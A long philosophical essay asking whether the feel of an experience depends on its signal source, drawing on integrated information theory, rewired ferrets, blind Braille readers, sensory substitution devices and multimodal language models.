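| Rule | Information about the next state | Lost by cutting A's signal to B | Lost by cutting B's signal to A |
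|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each unit keeps its own state | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| A keeps its state and B copies A | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

In IIT, whether a network counts as a whole depends on the cut that makes the least difference. Only the first network loses something whichever signal we cut, so only it counts as a whole. The third doesn't because signals pass through it in only one direction. The little processor that subtracts each number from the next doesn't count as a whole for the same reason, so according to IIT it has no experience, whether its cable leads to a camera or a microphone.

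Overlapping groups of units can each pass this test, but under IIT only the group with the highest score is a complex. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues, three units, A, B and C, influence one another to different degrees. The pair A and B scores 0.17, all three units together score 0.13, and A alone scores 0.06. The pair is therefore the complex, and C is part of its surroundings.

The last step is to work out what each part of the complex contributes. In the copying network, A is on, which fixes that B was on and will be on. B is off, which fixes that A was off and will be off. The theory calls each of these links between a part, its cause and its effect a distinction. Together, A and B fix nothing more than they do separately, so the pair has no distinction of its own. Two distinctions are related if their causes or effects concern the same units in the same states, as could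 happen in a larger network if two units both helped to fix the state of a third. All the distinctions and relations together form the system's cause-effect structure.

IIT identifies the quality of an experience with this structure. It measures the amount of experience as Φ (phi), the sum of the scores of all the distinctions and relations. Two systems could therefore have the same Φ but different experiences.

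None of these figures depends on what we call the states. If we swap the labels "on" and "off" for A's two states, the rule for copying becomes a rule for doing the opposite, but every number in the table stays the same. IIT's information therefore meets Ma and Kanai's requirement that a property relevant to consciousness should not depend on an observer's labels. The calculation also has no terms for light or sound.

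### Why a grid might feel like space

In 2019 Andrew Haun and Tononi used the theory to explain why visual space feels extended. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes Haun and Tononi's model as a flat grid in which each unit exchanges signals with its neighbours. A group of units contributes a distinction only if every way of dividing it in two cuts a connection. A group with a gap in it contributes nothing as a whole, because dividing it at the gap cuts no connections.

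A row of six units has 21 groups without gaps, counting the single units and the whole row, while a grid of two rows of three has 40. So the two arrangements have different cause-effect structures, even though the same list of six numbers could describe either one.

The unbroken groups overlap in the same way as regions of the visual field. Someone looking at a blank wall can pick out a small spot inside a larger one, or two spots that partly overlap and together make up a third. Haun and Tononi propose that each spot corresponds to an unbroken group of units, and that the wall looks extended because of how these groups overlap. Their proposal goes further than the quality spaces that researchers build from people's judgements of similarity, because it derives the structure from connections that an anatomist could look for.

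But the match may not be enough to explain the feeling. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that IIT assigns more consciousness to some very simple networks than to a human brain. According to Fallon, Tononi accepted this and added that even a flat grid of logic gates would be highly conscious. Barrett and colleagues think this is less absurd than it sounds, because an idle grid would have an unchanging experience of empty space, without even a sense of time. They admit that it may still seem implausible for such a grid to experience anything. If the theory is right, the grid has the spatial side of seeing even though no light has ever reached it.

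Comolatti and colleagues (2024) used a different arrangement to explain why time seems to flow. In a chain of units that all send signals in one direction, a given group influences different units from those that influence it. Barrett and colleagues report that this asymmetry is meant to correspond to the felt direction of time. But a strictly one-way chain would fail IIT's test of wholeness, so it would presumably have to belong to a larger complex with connections running back.

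### Meaning without reference

In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) extend this approach from the feeling of an experience to its meaning. They hold that "the meaning is the feeling". On their view, an external stimulus only triggers a state of the complex, and the complex's own connections supply the meaning. An experience would therefore mean the same in a dream as in waking life.

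They illustrate this with two simulated networks of 13 units. In each, eight units register an external pattern, four detectors respond to certain arrangements within it, and a final unit comes on when any detector does. The detectors in the first network respond to two or three adjacent active units with inactive units on either side, while those in the second respond to one or three. When the researchers presented a pattern with three adjacent active units, all 13 units settled into the same states in both networks. But the cause-effect structures differed, because the detectors would have responded differently to other patterns. If the theory is right and such networks had experiences, those experiences would differ even though the activity was the same.

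The researchers also varied the source of the pattern. In one simulated environment, a single process produced three active units at a time. In another, two processes each produced a pair of active units, and the pairs sometimes overlapped to make three. The third contained only random noise, in which three adjacent units were sometimes active by chance. In the examples they compare, the first network went into the same state each time, so its experience would be identical according to IIT. Yet only the first environment contained anything that the experience could represent.

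These examples demonstrate the definitions but don't test whether they are true of consciousness. Even for networks this small, the full calculation would have taken too long. With every unit off and no input, the part of the first network's structure that the researchers computed had 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations.

Mayner and colleagues still need to explain why experiences usually fit the world. They suggest that evolution, development and learning shape an animal's connections so that important features of its surroundings trigger rich and varied structures. They call this fit "matching" and measure it by comparing the structures that a typical sequence of stimuli triggers with those that random stimuli trigger. Each network they tested matched the environment containing its preferred patterns better than it matched the other environment, as expected from its design.

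History therefore matters less here than it does for Dretske or Millikan. An animal's ancestry explains how it got its connections, but its present connections and state determine what its experience means. Swampman would have the same experiences as Davidson from the moment Swampman appeared.

### What the theory predicts for sight and hearing

If IIT is right, seeing deep blue and hearing middle C differ because they have different cause-effect structures. Someone who knew a brain's present state and every relevant connection in it could in principle tell which experience was occurring without knowing whether the signals had come from an eye or an ear. If a sound put the complex into exactly the state that a blue surface usually causes, and left its connections unchanged, the person would see blue. If signals from the ear gradually changed the connections, the person's experience could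 change too.

The theory is much less specific about which structure belongs to which sense. Sight and hearing both involve space and time. We see extended walls and moving things, and we hear flowing melodies and sounds coming from the left or the right. So giving the grid to sight and the chain to hearing wouldn't distinguish them. Touch presents a surface too, so a grid can't be what distinguishes seeing a tile from feeling it. Barrett and colleagues say that researchers are still trying to link particular architectures to qualities such as colour. Until they do this for both colour and pitch, IIT implies that sight and hearing have different structures but doesn't specify the difference.

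The best-known evidence for IIT doesn't help with this question because it concerns whether someone is conscious, not whether she is seeing or hearing. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response, which is more varied and spreads further in people who are awake than in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. That fits the idea that consciousness requires both information and integration, but Barrett and colleagues note that it may fit other theories equally well.

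### Searle, Koch and Tononi

In January 2013 The New York Review of Books published Searle's review of a book by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a leading supporter of IIT. Searle repeated the objection he had made to Chalmers, that information exists only relative to an observer. If he is right, a theory that explains consciousness by information already presupposes a conscious observer.

Koch and Tononi replied that they agreed with Searle that consciousness exists whether or not anyone observes it. They denied that his objection applied to integrated information, which they described as differences that make a difference to the system itself. Searle answered that they had only changed the name. He quoted Tononi's statement from 2008 that even a photodiode, a simple light sensor, "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness". Searle said that the photodiode knows nothing and that its information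 exists only for someone who knows what the device does. He thought the same was true of smartphones and protons.

We can test both positions by asking what would change the photodiode's information. Suppose it consists of a sensor that comes on in the light and a detector that copies the sensor. An engineer can decide that "on" means "dark" without changing anything in the device, so Searle is right to that extent. But whether the detector also sends a signal back to the sensor depends on the wiring. The device resembles the third network in the table, which isn't a whole, if there is no such signal, and may resemble the first if there is. Interpreting the device differently can't change which network it resembles.

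So Searle's objection doesn't apply to integrated information, but Tononi also chose a poor example in the photodiode. In comments on a critical post by the neuroscientist Romain Brette, Larissa Albantakis, the 2022 paper's first author, says that an ordinary photodiode has a Φ of zero. An earlier paper on IIT had described a special one with two inputs and internal feedback. Even that device has a Φ above zero only when exactly one of its inputs is on.

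Fallon defends IIT against Searle by comparing a camera with a brain. The light sensors in a camera don't affect one another, so although the picture informs anyone who looks at it, the camera as a whole makes no difference to itself. The neurons in a brain do affect one another. Fallon adds that Searle has always thought consciousness depends on special causal powers of the brain. IIT is an attempt to specify those powers, so Searle might have reason to welcome the theory.

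Fallon defends integrated information well but concedes more to Searle than he needs to. He treats the information in the camera as relative to an observer, but information in Dretske's sense needs no observer. The camera's information differs from integrated information because it concerns something outside the camera.

In another objection, which he considered the deepest, Searle asked why it should feel like anything to be a system, even if physics alone settled how much integrated information the system had. Koch and Tononi don't answer this in their letter. IIT assumes that experience exists and then proposes an identity, so it can't also derive experience from physical facts. This limits what the theory explains, but it doesn't make the information observer-relative.

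### Who supplies the alternatives

*The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) questions the step from information to experience. In Tononi's early account, a person looking into a dark room is more conscious than a photodiode because the photodiode rules out only light, while her brain rules out every other scene she could have perceived, including, in Cerullo's example, blue elephants running around the room. Cerullo doesn't share the intuition that ruling out alternatives produces consciousness, and he finds no argument for it. He also invents a rival theory in which consciousness depends on the amount of information travelling in loops. It makes the same predictions as IIT about two of Tononi's preferred examples, the cerebellum and patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated.

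His criticism led him to reject a version of the theory which said that each experience is what it is because it differs from other possible experiences. Albantakis and colleagues now say only that an experience is the specific way it is. That is easier to accept, but the theory's mathematics still uses alternatives. The 2 bits in the copying network come from comparing what happens with the average over four possible starting states, so the theory needs a reason to think that this comparison matters to experience.

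In *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, Brette argues that information reduces uncertainty, but a photodiode has no prior knowledge and so no uncertainty to reduce. The person who lists its possible states has that knowledge and attributes the information to the device. Brette imagines two identical photodiodes that have always been in the dark, each under its own box. An experimenter will later lift the first box but never the second. Brette thinks IIT implies that the first device is conscious and the second isn't, although they are exactly alike. If so, consciousness as IIT defines it isn't intrinsic to the device.

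Albantakis replies that this misapplies the theory. The calculation holds everything outside the system fixed in its current state, so what will happen to the box is irrelevant and both photodiodes get the same result. By the same reasoning, the neurons in Brette's example, cooled until they can't fire, contribute nothing to experience while they are cold, even if they could later be warmed. She adds that the system doesn't have to know its alternatives. A gate is an AND gate because it comes on only when both its inputs are on, and it has that property even while both are off.

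Her answer is convincing about the gate, because what the gate would do depends on how its parts are connected now. A researcher can also list the gate's possible states incorrectly, for example by including one that it can't enter, so the alternatives don't exist only in the researcher's mind. Albantakis acknowledges that this argument assumes a transition probability matrix captures everything physical about a system, and she says that the assumption is open to debate.

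As with effective information, the theorist still chooses how much weight to give each starting state. If the copying network's present state had a weight of ½ instead of ¼, it would carry 1 bit about the next state instead of 2. Albantakis and colleagues argue for equal weights on the grounds that observed frequencies would reflect an outside observer's perspective. That is a reason to leave out observed frequencies, but it doesn't clearly show that equal weights belong to the system itself.

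Equal weights also depend on how finely we divide the states. A neuron's voltage varies continuously, and Barrett and colleagues point out that its values can't all be weighted equally unless the voltage has definite limits. According to IIT, the right level of detail is the one at which integrated information is greatest, so the system rather than the observer determines it. But Barrett and colleagues say that no one has investigated how to find that level. The formulas also require the next state to depend only on the present one, but if we record only whether a neuron is firing, whether it fires next may also depend on how recently it last fired. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the calculation currently gives no result for a brain, and that researchers who claim to have approximated Φ in one have measured something else.

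These are serious problems for the theory, but they don't support Searle. If equal weights are the wrong choice, IIT is mistaken about which physical property matters to consciousness, but the right property could still be as independent of observers as mass is. The critics have shown that nobody yet has a definition of integrated information that works for the systems we most want to understand.

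### What becomes of the objection

IIT implies that a certain kind of information determines what an experience is like, but it isn't the kind the objector meant, which was information about light or sound. A person could carry a great deal of information about light in parts of her brain outside the complex, and none of it would contribute to her experience. The idle grid would have an experience of space without carrying information about anything around it. So if IIT is right, then the reply is correct that ordinary content can't ground phenomenal character.

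The objector could adopt IIT's idea of intrinsic meaning instead. He could then reject premise 1, since what happens inside the complex would settle whether an experience had a visual meaning. But he could no longer use the meaning to explain the feeling, because Mayner and colleagues say the two are the same. The explanation would have to come from the cause-effect structure, and "visual information" would be a name for one kind of structure.

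IIT also doesn't fully support premise 4, the claim that what an experience is like depends on nothing outside the subject. Under IIT, only the highest-scoring of several overlapping systems is conscious, so a system's surroundings can affect whether it has any experience. Cerullo cites an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a tiny organism becomes part of someone's brain. If the brain and the organism together scored higher than the brain alone, the person would lose consciousness and a larger subject would replace her. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that this dependence contradicts IIT's claim that experience is intrinsic. Barrett and colleagues answer that "intrinsic" may mean only that an experience doesn't depend on any outside observer's point of view.

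That answer removes the contradiction but leaves IIT with only the weaker version of premise 4. This doesn't support the objector's original view, because the outside facts that matter in IIT are whether the system belongs to a larger whole and which inputs it is receiving now. Whether those inputs began as light or sound makes no difference unless it has changed the system's connections.

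## What people and animals perceive when one sense's signals take another route

The nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes Müller's doctrine of specific nerve energies holds that the quality of a sensation depends on which nerve is active, not on what activated it. On this view, people see light when they press on a closed eye because the pressure excites the optic nerve. The same pressure on an arm excites nerves from the skin, so they feel touch.

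But the doctrine doesn't explain why the nerve matters. Signals from the eye normally go to the visual cortex at the back of the brain, and signals from the ear go to the auditory cortex at the sides, so the source of the signals and the area that receives them usually change together. To separate their effects, we would have to send signals from the eye to the auditory cortex and find out whether the subject saw or heard a flash of light.

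In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë name the two possible results of such rerouting. In cortical deference, an area with a new source of input produces the kind of experience that normally goes with that source. In cortical dominance, the area keeps producing the kind of experience it produced before. Dominance would count against the objector, because states about light would then give rise to hearing. Deference would suit him better. Premise 4 is that what an experience is like depends on nothing outside the subject, and deference would contradict it only if the new source changed the experience without changing anything inside the subject.

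### Light signals in the auditory cortex

Ferrets are born so early in development that surgeons can redirect the fibres from their eyes before many of the brain's circuits have formed. Sur (2015), in *Cortical Development*, reviews experiments in which he and others made fibres from the retina grow into the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. The researchers did not alter the path from the thalamus to the cortex, but it now carried activity that began in the eye.

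As a result, the auditory cortex, which normally contains a one-dimensional map of the cochlea, formed a two-dimensional map of the retina in these ferrets. Many of its cells also came to respond to edges at a particular angle or to movement in a particular direction. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found that cells that responded most strongly to the same angle formed groups, as they do in the visual cortex. Sur adds that experiments on hamsters had similar results, although some of the hamsters' cells responded to both light and sound.

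To find out what the ferrets perceived, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the animals to make one response to light and another to sound, using stimuli that reached the normal side. Then they showed them a light in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served. The ferrets made the response for light, whereas a ferret that heard the light might be expected to make the response for sound. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, report that when the researchers destroyed the visual part of the thalamus, it made no significant difference to the ferrets' performance. When they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets could still detect sounds, but their response to the light was badly impaired.

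The ferrets were using the auditory cortex to respond to light, but they couldn't report what it was like. Hurley and Noë mention Ned Block's suggestion to them that the area might have changed what it represents and does without changing the quality of the experience. The ferrets could also have learned to give both kinds of signal the same response, however each felt, because a lamp could pass from the normal side's part of their view to the rewired side's part whenever they turned their heads, showing them that the two kinds of signal belonged together.

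The test also allowed only two answers, and the correct answer may be somewhere between them. Sur reports that the sideways connections within the rewired cortex formed smaller and more regular patches than those in a normal auditory cortex, but larger and looser ones than those in a visual cortex. If neural patterns determine what an experience is like, as Pautz's evidence about smell suggests, the light may have produced an experience only partly like ordinary seeing.

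Even if the ferrets saw the light normally, we couldn't tell whether this was because the signals were about light or because they had given the cortex a structure like that of the visual cortex. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, found that the rewiring also changed the connections between the two halves of the brain. But Hurley and Noë note that the rewired area kept its links with other auditory areas and gained none with the visual cortex. A structuralist would therefore have to say which of these connections matter for seeing.

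### Whether the auditory cortex took on a new function

Makin and Krakauer argue that areas of the cortex never reorganise, by which they mean acquire an ability they did not already have. They describe an experiment in which researchers destroyed the patch of a mouse's cortex that served one whisker. Some nearby cells that already responded to that whisker came to respond more strongly, but only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on the remaining one. The surrounding cells that served other whiskers did not switch to the whisker that had lost its patch.

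Makin and Krakauer count a brain area as reorganised only if it receives a new input and carries out a new computation, and both changes matter to what the animal does. They accept that the ferrets' auditory cortex had a new input and a new map of angles. But the ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require cells that respond to edges at particular angles. Makin and Krakauer prefer an explanation that von Melchner's team had also suggested, which is that the main sensory areas carry out similar operations whichever sense supplies the input.

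Besides detecting light, the ferrets could distinguish coarser stripes from finer ones through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than through a normal one. This doesn't show that they used the map of angles, so Makin and Krakauer's criticism stands. But that criticism is about what the cortex can do, and the ferrets could have seen the light even if their auditory cortex had used only abilities it already had.

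If the main sensory areas carry out the same operations, the auditory cortex is a little like the processor that subtracts each number from the next, whatever the numbers represent. This gives some support to premise 1, that what happens inside a system does not determine whether its content is visual or auditory. Hurley and Noë make a similar point by imagining a microscopic alien who lands among the neurons of the visual system. They think the alien couldn't tell from the activity around it whether an experience was occurring, let alone whether it was visual.

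But an alien who could trace the connections could find a two-dimensional map in the rewired cortex and a one-dimensional map in a normal auditory cortex, even if every neuron worked the same way in both. It still couldn't conclude that the two-dimensional map was visual, because a map of the skin would be two-dimensional too. Makin and Krakauer's argument therefore makes it unlikely that sight depends on a special kind of computation in one area, but leaves open whether it depends on the way many such areas are organised and connected.

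### Stimulating the visual cortex of blind people

Unlike ferrets, people can say what they feel. When people who have been blind from an early age read Braille, their visual cortex becomes active. Transcranial magnetic stimulation can disturb that activity by sending a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex from a coil held against the head. Hurley and Noë describe a 1997 experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which stimulating the visual cortex caused early-blind readers to make mistakes. Some reported extra or missing dots, and others said the dots made no sense. Stimulating the same area in sighted people disturbed their vision but not their sense of touch.

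Hurley and Noë regard this as deference, with the visual cortex now producing experiences of touch. That is plausible for the extra dots, but stimulation could disrupt reading without changing what people feel. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that stimulating the visual cortex also impairs early-blind people's memory for words and their ability to locate sounds. It also describes an expert Braille reader who completely lost the ability to read after a stroke damaged the visual cortex on both sides. An area that helps people remember words might help them recognise Braille letters without affecting how the dots feel.

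The same distinction applies to *rTMS of the occipital cortex abolishes Braille reading and repetition priming* (Kupers, Pappens and Maertens de Noordhout, 2007), which used repeated pulses. Blind participants made significantly more errors after stimulation of the visual cortex, but not after stimulation of the main touch area. This is good evidence that the visual cortex helps blind people read Braille, but it doesn't show which area is responsible for the feeling in their fingers.

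Stronger evidence comes from magnetic pulses to the brain that make people feel a touch when nothing is touching them. In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*, Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006) trained early-blind, late-blind and sighted people to use a device that turns images into patterns of electrical stimulation on the tongue. They stimulated each person's visual cortex before and after the training. After training, blind participants felt touches on the tongue, and the location of the touches depended on which part of the visual cortex was stimulated. Sighted participants, who had trained in blindfolds, performed the task equally well but felt no such touches. Kupers and colleagues concluded that what someone perceives when a brain area is active reflects the area's new source of input.

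Maurice Ptito and others studied Braille readers in *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2008). When the researchers stimulated the visual cortex with magnetic pulses, sighted participants reported only flashes of light, while some of the early-blind participants felt touches on their fingers. People who read Braille faster, more skilfully or for more hours a day tended to have more places in the visual cortex where a pulse produced these feelings.

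Activity in the touch area could also explain both results. Ptito and his colleagues suggest that a pathway connects the touch area to the visual cortex in early-blind people. If signals can also travel the other way, a pulse to the visual cortex might activate the touch area, and activity there might produce the feeling. The touch area would then be doing what it always does, and the visual cortex would not have taken on the character of touch. The link with reading practice fits either explanation, since practice could strengthen the pathway or change the visual cortex itself. Researchers could test the two explanations by suppressing the touch area and then stimulating the visual cortex. If people still felt touches, the case for deference would be much stronger.

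Another reason to be careful is that the human experiments don't separate the source of the signals from the usual area as cleanly as the ferret experiments did. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* (2024) discusses an imaging study of people blind from birth that found strong activity in the visual cortex in response to other senses, but reported no such activity in the visual part of the thalamus. So the signals probably reach the visual cortex through other parts of the cortex. In a blind reader, signals from the fingers still reach the touch area, and may reach the visual cortex only after that, whereas in the ferrets the light signals could bypass the visual cortex altogether.

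Activity in the visual cortex doesn't prove that the area contributes to perception. Silson, Gouws and colleagues (*In a Case of Longstanding Low Vision Regions of Visual Cortex*, 2022) studied a person known as S, who has very poor sight but can read both greatly enlarged print and Braille. The central part of S's visual cortex responds to Braille, but the researchers concluded from magnetic stimulation that it plays no causal role in telling Braille characters apart.

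### When the experience follows the old area

Sometimes touch produces an experience of light. In *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience* (2011), 18 blind people and 10 blindfolded sighted people spent three months learning to identify shapes with a device that stimulated the skin. Seven of the blind participants reported, without prompting, seeing flashes of light that matched the touches. Electrical recordings showed activity in the visual cortex of those seven, but not in the other 11 blind participants. None of the sighted participants reported flashes.

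This looks like dominance, since signals from the skin reached the visual cortex and the person saw light. But activity in the visual cortex can't be enough by itself to produce flashes. *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness* (2012) found that people who had never had visual experiences showed activity in several visual areas when they recognised shapes by touch after training. Whether touch can produce flashes may depend on what the visual cortex did earlier in life, such as whether it ever received signals from working eyes.

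Hurley and Noë give two more examples of dominance. After someone loses an arm, signals from her face may spread into the neighbouring area of cortex that used to serve the arm. A touch on her cheek can then also feel like a touch on the missing arm. The other example is synaesthesia, in which one kind of stimulus regularly produces an additional experience of another kind. Some people experience colours when they hear words, and an imaging study found that spoken words activated a colour area in their visual cortex. Hurley and Noë caution that unusual connections may not cause synaesthesia.

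| Case | Usual sense of the source, and of the area | When the new input began | What the experience seems to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch on the face felt in a missing arm | Touch, touch | After the amputation | The area |
| Colours that accompany spoken words | Hearing, sight | As early as people can remember | The area |
| Rewired ferrets | Sight, hearing | Soon after birth | The source, judging by behaviour |
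| Touches felt by early-blind Braille readers | Touch, sight | After early blindness | The source, unless the pulse activates the touch area |
| Flashes seen by seven trained blind people | Touch, sight | Apparently during training | The area |

The experience doesn't always follow the source when the new input comes from a different sense, as the coloured words and the flashes show. The coloured words also show that an early start isn't enough to make the experience follow the source, though it could still be necessary. In people who had lost their sight at about 14 or later, Cohen and colleagues found no activity in the visual cortex during Braille reading, and magnetic stimulation there didn't disturb the reading. So we can't learn from those people what happens when touch signals do reach the visual cortex after a late loss of sight. Hurley and Noë add that even a rule with no exceptions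 wouldn't explain why an early start or a different sense should matter.

### A camera connected to the skin

In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues began publishing experiments on devices that let blind people use a camera by touch. As Hurley and Noë describe them, a camera on the user's head or shoulder controls a set of vibrators or electrodes on her back or thigh, turning patterns of light into patterns of touch. At first, users feel only a pattern on the skin. After practice, sometimes only a few minutes, they report objects at a distance from them, some partly hiding others. This happens only if they control the camera. If it stays still or someone else moves it, they go on reporting only touch.

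The signals travel from the skin to the touch area both before and after the practice, so the area that receives them can't explain the change. Their source can't explain it either. The pattern on the user's back depends on the light that reaches the camera, so from the first minute it carries information about light, on Dretske's definition. If that were enough to make an experience visual, she would see before she had learned to use the device, and even when someone else held the camera.

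Representationalists can respond that what they call content is more than information. Before the practice, the user's experience may represent only vibrations on her back, and afterwards it may also represent a chair in front of a door. Its content and character would then have changed together, as their theory predicts. This is a good answer, but it makes content depend on how she has learned to use the signals as well as on what they carry information about.

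It is also uncertain how visual the new experience is. Users mainly report spatial information, such as where things are and which is in front. A blind person with a cane may likewise notice the kerb at its tip without attending to the pressure on her palm, and nobody would say she sees it. A user might also feel the pattern on her back and infer, quickly and without effort, where the chair is. Hurley and Noë accept that users may still feel the touches if they attend to them. They claim at least that the new experience is like sight in some respects, since it presents things at a distance and one thing can block another from view. The reports support that claim better than the claim that users see.

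Macpherson's *Cross-Modal Experiences* (2011) helps explain why people disagree about these cases. She lists four tests for whether an experience is visual, similar to Grice's. A trained user's experience is tactile by the tests of sensory system and stimulus, because it begins with vibration on the skin. It is partly visual by the test of what it represents, which includes shapes at a distance but apparently not colours. Macpherson thinks we should use all four tests rather than choose between them. But the objector needs the remaining test, what the experience is like, which is the hardest to apply.

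### The sensorimotor explanation

Hurley and Noë think that control of the camera matters because perceiving is a skill. When someone walks towards a door, it takes up more of her visual field, and when she turns left, it moves to the right. If she blinks, it disappears for a moment. Sounds follow different rules. A radio gets louder as she approaches it, and blinking makes no difference. On their account, an experience is visual if the perceiver has a practical grasp of the rules typical of sight, and auditory if the rules she grasps are those typical of hearing. A user can learn that the pattern on her back follows many of the rules of sight if she moves the camera herself, but not if she sits still while someone else moves it.

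They support this account with a case the psychologist James Taylor described in 1962, in which a man wore goggles that swapped left and right. At first, things on the man's left looked as if they were on his right, and everything seemed to move when he turned his head. After much practice, things appeared on the correct side again, but this depended on what he had practised. After he had spent a long time cycling, buildings appeared on the correct side, but the writing on them still looked reversed until he had also practised reading. His optic nerve and visual cortex kept the same connections throughout, so the change seems to have come from learning how what he saw varied with his movements.

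The account also fits the ferrets, because activity in their auditory cortex would have changed as they moved their eyes. It fits synaesthesia less well. Someone who experiences yellow when she hears "Wednesday" can't make the yellow go away by closing her eyes, and she has had her whole life to learn that it follows the sound. If the way signals change with movement determines the kind of experience, it is hard to see why she still experiences the yellow as a colour.

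Hurley and Noë claim that their account makes the difference between the senses understandable in a way that a link to a brain area does not. They think that once we know certain rules are typical of sight, we no longer feel a need to ask why following those rules should be like seeing. This is persuasive for the spatial side of sight. If something appears to grow as we approach it and disappears behind other things, it makes sense that perceiving it should seem like seeing. The account is much less persuasive for colour. Hurley and Noë hold that seeing red and seeing green also involve different rules, though subtler ones, but someone who knew all the rules for deep blue might still wonder why it looks as it does.

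The objector could use the sensorimotor account to revise his view. Macpherson treats it as a version of the view that we should sort the senses by what experiences represent. Visual information would then include information about how things change as the perceiver moves, not just about light. This would explain why the trained user's experience becomes more like seeing, even though the same kind of light reaches the camera as before. The difference between sight and hearing would also depend on a relation between movement and stimulation, which exists whether or not anyone interprets the perceiver's brain.

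It is less clear whether the account conflicts with premise 4. Hurley and Noë say it is compatible with the view that experience can't change unless something in the brain does. The rules of movement could shape the brain, and the brain's state could then determine the experience. *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?* attributes a bolder hypothesis to them, that the physical basis of consciousness is probably the brain's activity together with a body interacting with its surroundings. According to the paper, Noë allows that a brain in very different conditions might have some kind of experience, but doubts that it could have the rich and stable kind people normally have. The bolder hypothesis contradicts premise 4 if the subject is the brain. But the experiments give little reason to prefer it to the more cautious view, because the brains of people who learned to use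 the camera or the goggles had changed too.

### What the experiments can't hold fixed

In all these experiments, the subjects' brains changed along with the input. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed a new map, practice with the camera changed its users' brains, and years of reading Braille probably strengthened connections in blind readers' brains. The results therefore fit the view that experience depends on a brain's internal organisation, which outside signals help to build. Integrated information theory is one version of this view.

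These experiments also don't support premise 3, the claim that the mapping that determines a state's content depends on an observer. The surgeons changed where the ferrets' nerve fibres went, and the engineers changed what made the skin vibrate. Nobody changed perception by reinterpreting the same signals from outside. A biologist who insisted that activity in a rewired ferret's auditory cortex was about sound would have wrongly predicted how the ferret responded to the light.

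To test premise 4 directly, a researcher would have to change the source of the signals without changing anything in the brain, just as the switch connected the processor to a camera or a microphone without changing the processor. The person would then say the same things and press the same buttons as before, even if his experience had changed. Researchers can use reports to learn which brain changes accompany a shift from touch to something more like sight, but they can't use them to detect a change in experience that occurs without any change in the brain.

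## Networks that process text, images and sound in one format

Artificial neural networks can't settle premise 4 either, because two exact copies that received the same numbers from different sources would give the same output. But researchers can use them to find out what different kinds of input have in common. Many networks now accept pictures and recordings as well as text, and some pass all three through the same layers of calculation. When developers publish a network, researchers can inspect every number inside it.

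### How pixels and sounds become vectors

*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) studies two such networks, Google's Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small from the company Thinking Machines. Gemma turns every piece of input into a vector of 3,840 numbers. For text, it looks up the vector for each token (a word or part of a word) in a table. It cuts a picture into squares of 48 by 48 pixels. Each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so a square has 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 values, and each number in the square's vector is a weighted sum of them. A recording arrives as 16,000 readings a second. Gemma converts each run of 640 readings, or 40 milliseconds of sound, in the same way but with different weights.

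The vectors then pass through 48 layers as a single sequence. In each layer, the network adjusts each vector using earlier ones in the sequence, then processes it on its own. Each layer uses the same weights for every vector, whether it came from a word, a patch of sky or a moment of birdsong.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design, in which a separate program converts a picture or recording into a series of codes before the network receives it. The network's vocabulary has 131,072 entries for text, 131,072 for images and 4,096 for audio, and it looks up a vector for an image code just as it does for a word. The number assigned to each code is arbitrary, like the names of the voltages in a logic gate.

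A network can use the same weights for all its inputs and still treat them differently. Harwath and colleagues gave Gemma 1,000 recordings of speech, each with the same neutral text and a plain gradient image. They then changed the text, the image or both. Through the first 12 layers, the vectors for the speech hardly changed, with similarity scores well above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. After that they changed more and more. The vectors for pictures also stayed almost the same for 12 layers, whatever caption came with them. Gemma therefore seems to process sounds and pictures separately before combining them with other inputs.

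This doesn't show that the early layers do different things to sounds and pictures, since they could perform the same operation on each separately. Better evidence comes from Harwath and colleagues, who found that Gemma's early layers represent speech in much the same way as networks built only for speech. There is also evidence that sharing weights worsens performance. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) compared networks that used the same weights for words and pictures throughout with networks that had separate weights for part of each layer. The separate weights improved text prediction, image generation and answers to questions about images.

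### Chalmers's puzzle

Suppose we type the pixel values of a small image into a model that accepts only text, with 10, 10, 10 on one line and 200, 200, 200 on the next. The model has the same information about the image as a network that receives the pixels directly. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) asks why such a small difference in format should make one input sensory and the other not. He thinks the puzzle is less pressing for people, because we process pictures and language in completely different ways.

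Chalmers distinguishes three meanings of "sensing": receiving input from the outside world, having a rich sensory experience, and representing things in an analog way, as a picture does. The typed numbers and the image file are both inputs, and both are normally digital, so only experience could clearly distinguish them. But we don't know whether either model has experiences.

Chalmers considers three possibilities: neither model can have sensory representations, experiences or concepts; both can, at least when the text-only model processes a suitable written version of an image; or only the multimodal model can, because text and images play different functional roles in it. He leaves the question open but leans towards saying that the text-only model can have them. He says such models handle written images so well that we might count this as a sort of sensing.

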